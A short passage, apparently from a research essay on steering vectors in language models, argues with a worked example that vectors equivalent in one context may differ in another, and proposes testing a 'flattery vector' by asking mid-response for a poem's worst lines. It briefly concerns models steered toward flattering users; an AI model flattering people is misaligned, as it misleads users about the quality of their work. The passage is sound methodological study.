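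The matrix $J$ also differs between contexts, so vectors that are equivalent in one context may not be equivalent in another. Suppose the output depends on the first entry in one context and on the sum of both entries in another. The vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) both have an effect of 2 in the first context, but effects of 2 and 7 in the second. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their equivalences persisted across different kinds of prompts. Still, Shih and colleagues varied the context to distinguish a changed state from a favoured answer, and one could test a flattery vector similarly. One could have the user ask, halfway through a response, for the poem's three worst lines, and compare how the steered and prompted models adapt.
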